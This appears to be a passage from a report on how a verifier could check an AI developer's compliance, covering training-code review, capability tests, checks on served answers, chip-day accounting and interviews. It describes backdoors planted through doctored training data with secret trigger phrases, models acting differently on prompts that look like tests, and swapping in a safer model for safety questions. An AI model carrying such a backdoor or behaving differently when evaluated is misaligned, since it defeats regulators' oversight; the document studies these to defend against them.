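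The verifier has to read the code as well as re-run it, because a re-run repeats whatever the code does. Baker and colleagues describe training code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the "data". A re-run would reproduce the declared checkpoint perfectly, even though no learning had taken place. They propose making the developer split its code into standard parts, with an update rule that can only add a simple function of the gradients to the old weights. The code that runs the finished model could also cheat, by switching to a safer model whenever a question was about safety. The verifier can avoid this by running the weights with its own code.

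### What capability tests can miss

A high score shows that the model can do the task. A low score is harder to interpret, because a better prompt, a search tool or a little extra training might have raised it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, for example, further training quickly undid the circuit breaking. A verifier with the weights should therefore include some extra training in its tests.

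A developer can also deliberately make a model fail. Baker and colleagues warn that doctored training data could plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. For example, the model might answer questions about pathogens wrongly unless the prompt contained a certain phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ possible five-token phrases, so the verifier could not realistically find the right one by guessing.

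A model might also respond differently to prompts that look like tests, whether or not the developer intended this. Taking some test prompts from records of real use would make the tests harder to recognise.

The verifier can also give the same test to the committed checkpoints in the training record, which an outside tester normally can't do. If the score on hazardous biology rises until day 40 and then drops sharply while other scores keep improving, something in the last few days of training caused the drop. The cause may be ordinary safety training, but the verifier knows which data to read.

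The tests themselves may still be poor. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was at an early stage, and that many important properties of AI systems might remain hard to verify even if the security and authenticity problems were solved. A regulator should therefore be more willing to act on a bad result than to relax after a good one.

### Checking the model that users receive

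The developer could pass every test and then serve a different model to the public. The developer controls the servers, so the verifier can't rely on its claim that they hold the right file. The verifier can instead check the answers the servers return.

The developer would hand over hashes of each answer with its prompt, settings and random seed, and keep the content itself, as with the gateway's records. The trusted cluster would then recompute a random sample of the answers from the committed weights. With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching a developer that used other weights for 1% of its answers, if recomputing an answer always reveals the switch. If each answer has 1,000 tokens, recomputing all 300 takes about $4.2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than two minutes.

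The recomputed answer might differ from the original even if the developer is honest. Baker and colleagues identify six possible causes and a remedy for each:

| Cause of a different answer | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software chooses tokens at random | Record the random seed |
| In some mixture-of-experts models, routing depends on the other questions in the batch | Repeat the whole batch |
| Rounding depends on the order of additions | Use whole-number arithmetic |
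| Chips treat numbers that are too large in different ways | Agree on one rule |
| Software rounds divisions in different ways | Agree on one rule |
| A hardware fault changes a value | Repeat the calculation |

They think these remedies are straightforward enough to make exact repetition feasible, which is harder in training because small differences build up over many steps. But a developer may not want to change the arithmetic of a service that millions of people use. If so, the verifier must check answers despite small numerical differences, which is the harder case that *DiFR* (2025) addresses.

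One approach is to count how often the served answer differs from what the committed model should have produced. The cluster runs the answer through the committed weights and uses the recorded seed to work out which token the model should have chosen at each position. It then continues from the token the user received, so one mismatch doesn't cause others later in the answer. Rounding changes the choice only when two tokens were almost tied, but a different model gives different probabilities, so it should produce more mismatches.

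Suppose, using invented rates, that honest answers differ from the recomputation at 1% of positions and answers from another model differ at 5%. In 1,000 tokens, the verifier would expect about 10 mismatches from the right model and 50 from the wrong one. If mismatches occur independently and the verifier sets its threshold at 25 mismatches, it would reject the right model less than once in 5,000 checks, and would accept the wrong one less than once in 5,000.

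The check is much weaker against a model that is nearly the same. If the other model's rate were 1.2%, about 30,000 tokens would in theory be enough to tell the two apart. But the honest rate might vary between 0.9% and 1.2% across chip types, and then more tokens wouldn't help.

After substantial fine-tuning, the committed weights no longer reproduce the model's answers, so the check fails even if the developer has done nothing wrong, whereas after very light fine-tuning the check might pass although the model has changed. The developer should therefore commit to each new version before deploying it and include a record of the extra training, and the verifier should repeat the capability tests. A model that changes every week has about thirteen versions a quarter. If customers can train their own adapters, there may be thousands, and the verifier could examine only a sample.

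Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the records would add only about 0.01% to the cost of producing the answers. Privacy is a bigger problem, since prompts can contain medical data or state secrets. They suggest letting the verifier choose records by their hashes, without seeing the prompts, so the developer has to keep only the chosen records. Large customers could store their own records.

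Even a perfect result covers only the answers that the developer recorded. A network tap at the edge of the data centre would make it harder to leave answers out, but it wouldn't capture answers from a copy of the model running elsewhere. Shavit points out that people can copy finished weights without detection and run them on consumer chips.

### Accounting for every chip-day

So far, the verifier has examined only what the developer declared. Many rules also forbid training certain other models, and nobody can hash a model whose existence the developer denies. Raw counts help here because they put an upper bound on the total work the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe how a developer would have to argue that it complied. It would list all its jobs, the verifier would check the list, and the chip time left over would have to be too short for a violation.

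Baker and colleagues explain that chips are the right thing to count because large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide and have fewer other uses than electricity. Data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

Over a 90-day quarter, the 4,096 chips provide 368,640 chip-days, and the declared run used about half of them. The other entries in this account are made-up examples of what a developer might give.

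| Use | Chip-days | Share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training run | 182,300 | 49.4% |
| Answering users' questions | 129,000 | 35.0% |
| Smaller experiments and fine-tuning | 29,500 | 8.0% |
| Idle or under repair | 9,400 | 2.6% |
| Unexplained | 18,400 | 5.0% |

An electricity meter on each server can show whether its chips were really idle. It is harder to decide how much time the declared jobs needed. Baker and colleagues describe three methods for this, which a verifier could partly combine.

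The simplest assumes that the developer worked efficiently:

$\text{chip-days explained} = \dfrac{\text{declared FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per chip-day} \times \text{utilisation}}$

At 40% utilisation, the declared run explains 182,300 chip-days. If the verifier believes a competent team would reach 45%, the run explains only 162,000. That leaves another 20,300 chip-days unexplained, more than the 5% that was already unexplained. The developer may have been less efficient than the verifier expected, or it may have reached 45%, finished the work in the equivalent of 39.6 days, and used the remaining five for something else. The uncertainty is larger when the chips are answering users' questions, because Baker and colleagues put utilisation for that work anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, the hardware and the software. They suggest offering technical help to developers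 that fall short of the expected figure, so that honest ones can pass.

Another method estimates how many operations the chips executed and compares this with what the declared jobs required. The developer could exaggerate how much it recalculated to save memory. If it falsely claimed to have recalculated the whole forward pass in every step, it could hide $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The verifier could limit recalculation, but this would make training less efficient. The verifier would also need a reliable count of operations, which a power reading alone doesn't provide.

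In the remaining method, the verifier runs the declared job on similar chips, records how their power use changes over time, and counts the chip-hours in the data centre that show the same pattern. Baker and colleagues do not settle whether a developer could run a job in fewer chip-hours and still imitate its pattern. Using this method with the efficiency formula may expose a trick that saves time, because the trick could also change the pattern.

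The developer might try to account for hidden work by padding its list of jobs. It could declare the same job twice or submit code with calculations its chips never ran. The verifier can search for duplicates and for code that doesn't affect the result, although Baker and colleagues consider the second search harder.

### What the unexplained time could train

At 40% utilisation, 18,400 chip-days amount to $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a tenth of the declared run. All 4,096 chips together would take four and a half days to do that much computation. The next table shows how much of the quarter various hidden jobs would need. The figures for GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM, language models from 2020 to 2022, come from Shavit.

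| Hidden job | FLOP | Share of the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the declared run's compute | 6.3 × 10²² | 0.5% |
| Model at the biological threshold in the revoked US order | 10²³ | 0.8% |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.5% |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10²³ | 4.5% |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Second model like the declared one | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 49% |
| Model at the EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 78% |

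The unexplained 5% of chip time is too little to train a second model like the declared one from scratch, and it is only a fifteenth of the EU threshold. The verifier could accept this gap for a rule about the largest training runs.

The verifier could not rule out a violation of a rule about a particular skill. The unexplained $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would be enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, repeat O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment with twenty different datasets, or run ten rounds of fine-tuning at 1% each, any of which could start from the declared model's own weights. To rule out one such round, the verifier would have to explain more than 99.5% of the chip time, and none of the three methods is that precise.

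The comparison with older models is also too reassuring, because training methods have improved since 2022. At the rates that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite, a developer in 2026 could achieve with $6.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP what took between $10^{25}$ and $8 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2022. That range is too wide to support a firm conclusion, but even its lower end is well above PaLM's training compute. Distilling from the declared model or using 8-bit arithmetic would let the developer achieve even more with the same chip time.

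Small gaps can also add up. A developer can save a checkpoint in March and continue training from it in April, so a 5% gap in each quarter gives it 40% of a declared run over a year. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total. It should include any gaps at the developer's other data centres, which requires knowing where they are. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Shavit thinks this is practical because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make sufficiently advanced chips.

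If five percent of the chip time is unexplained, that doesn't prove anyone cheated. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages, starting with a request for clarification and then moving to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. If the chips' firmware takes a memory snapshot about every ten days, as Shavit proposes, the 18,400 chip-days should have produced about 1,840 snapshots that investigators can ask about.

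### Evidence of purpose

Even if the verifier explained all the chip time, it would not know what the developer wanted the models for, since the same weights can serve many purposes. To learn that, it would need evidence from people and documents.

A verifier would naturally start with a project's budget, planning documents and contracts. In the earlier example of the vaccine company and the weapons group, the company would probably have contracts with laboratories running clinical trials, and correspondence with medical regulators. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance of a weapons project, then finds a contract that is ten times as likely to exist if there is a weapons project than if there isn't. The chance rises to about 34%. The contract doesn't prove that there is a weapons project, but it is better evidence than meter readings that would be the same for either project.

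People can forge documents, so Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the finances are consistent and whether the explanation is plausible. Their example is a large AI company that claims to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. Falsifying accounts also requires accountants, who may reveal the deception.

Interviews can reveal contradictions. An inspector might ask several engineers separately who requested a dataset and which team received the finished model. The two sides would agree on the topics beforehand so that the questions avoid trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but don't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

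Some employees may want to report a violation but fear being caught. Baker and colleagues propose that the developer regularly send its relevant staff to an office that the verifier controls. Everyone stays equally long, so nobody outside can tell who reported something. During the visit, employees can read the developer's declarations about their own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representative can see. This would also help with the unexplained chip time, because the engineer who scheduled the jobs can see whether one is missing from the list. Rewards might encourage more people to report violations. The US securities regulator awarded about $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

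Researchers disagree about how well this works. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and point to their long history. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a small, loyal group can keep a secret. A model's purpose is especially easy to hide this way, since hundreds of engineers may have to know how the model was trained but only a handful need to know who asked for it and why. The evidence is therefore likely to be much better for a company with outside customers, investors and auditors than for a secret state project.

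Because plans can change after the inspectors leave, the verifier would have to repeat the interviews and review new contracts for as long as the model remained in use.
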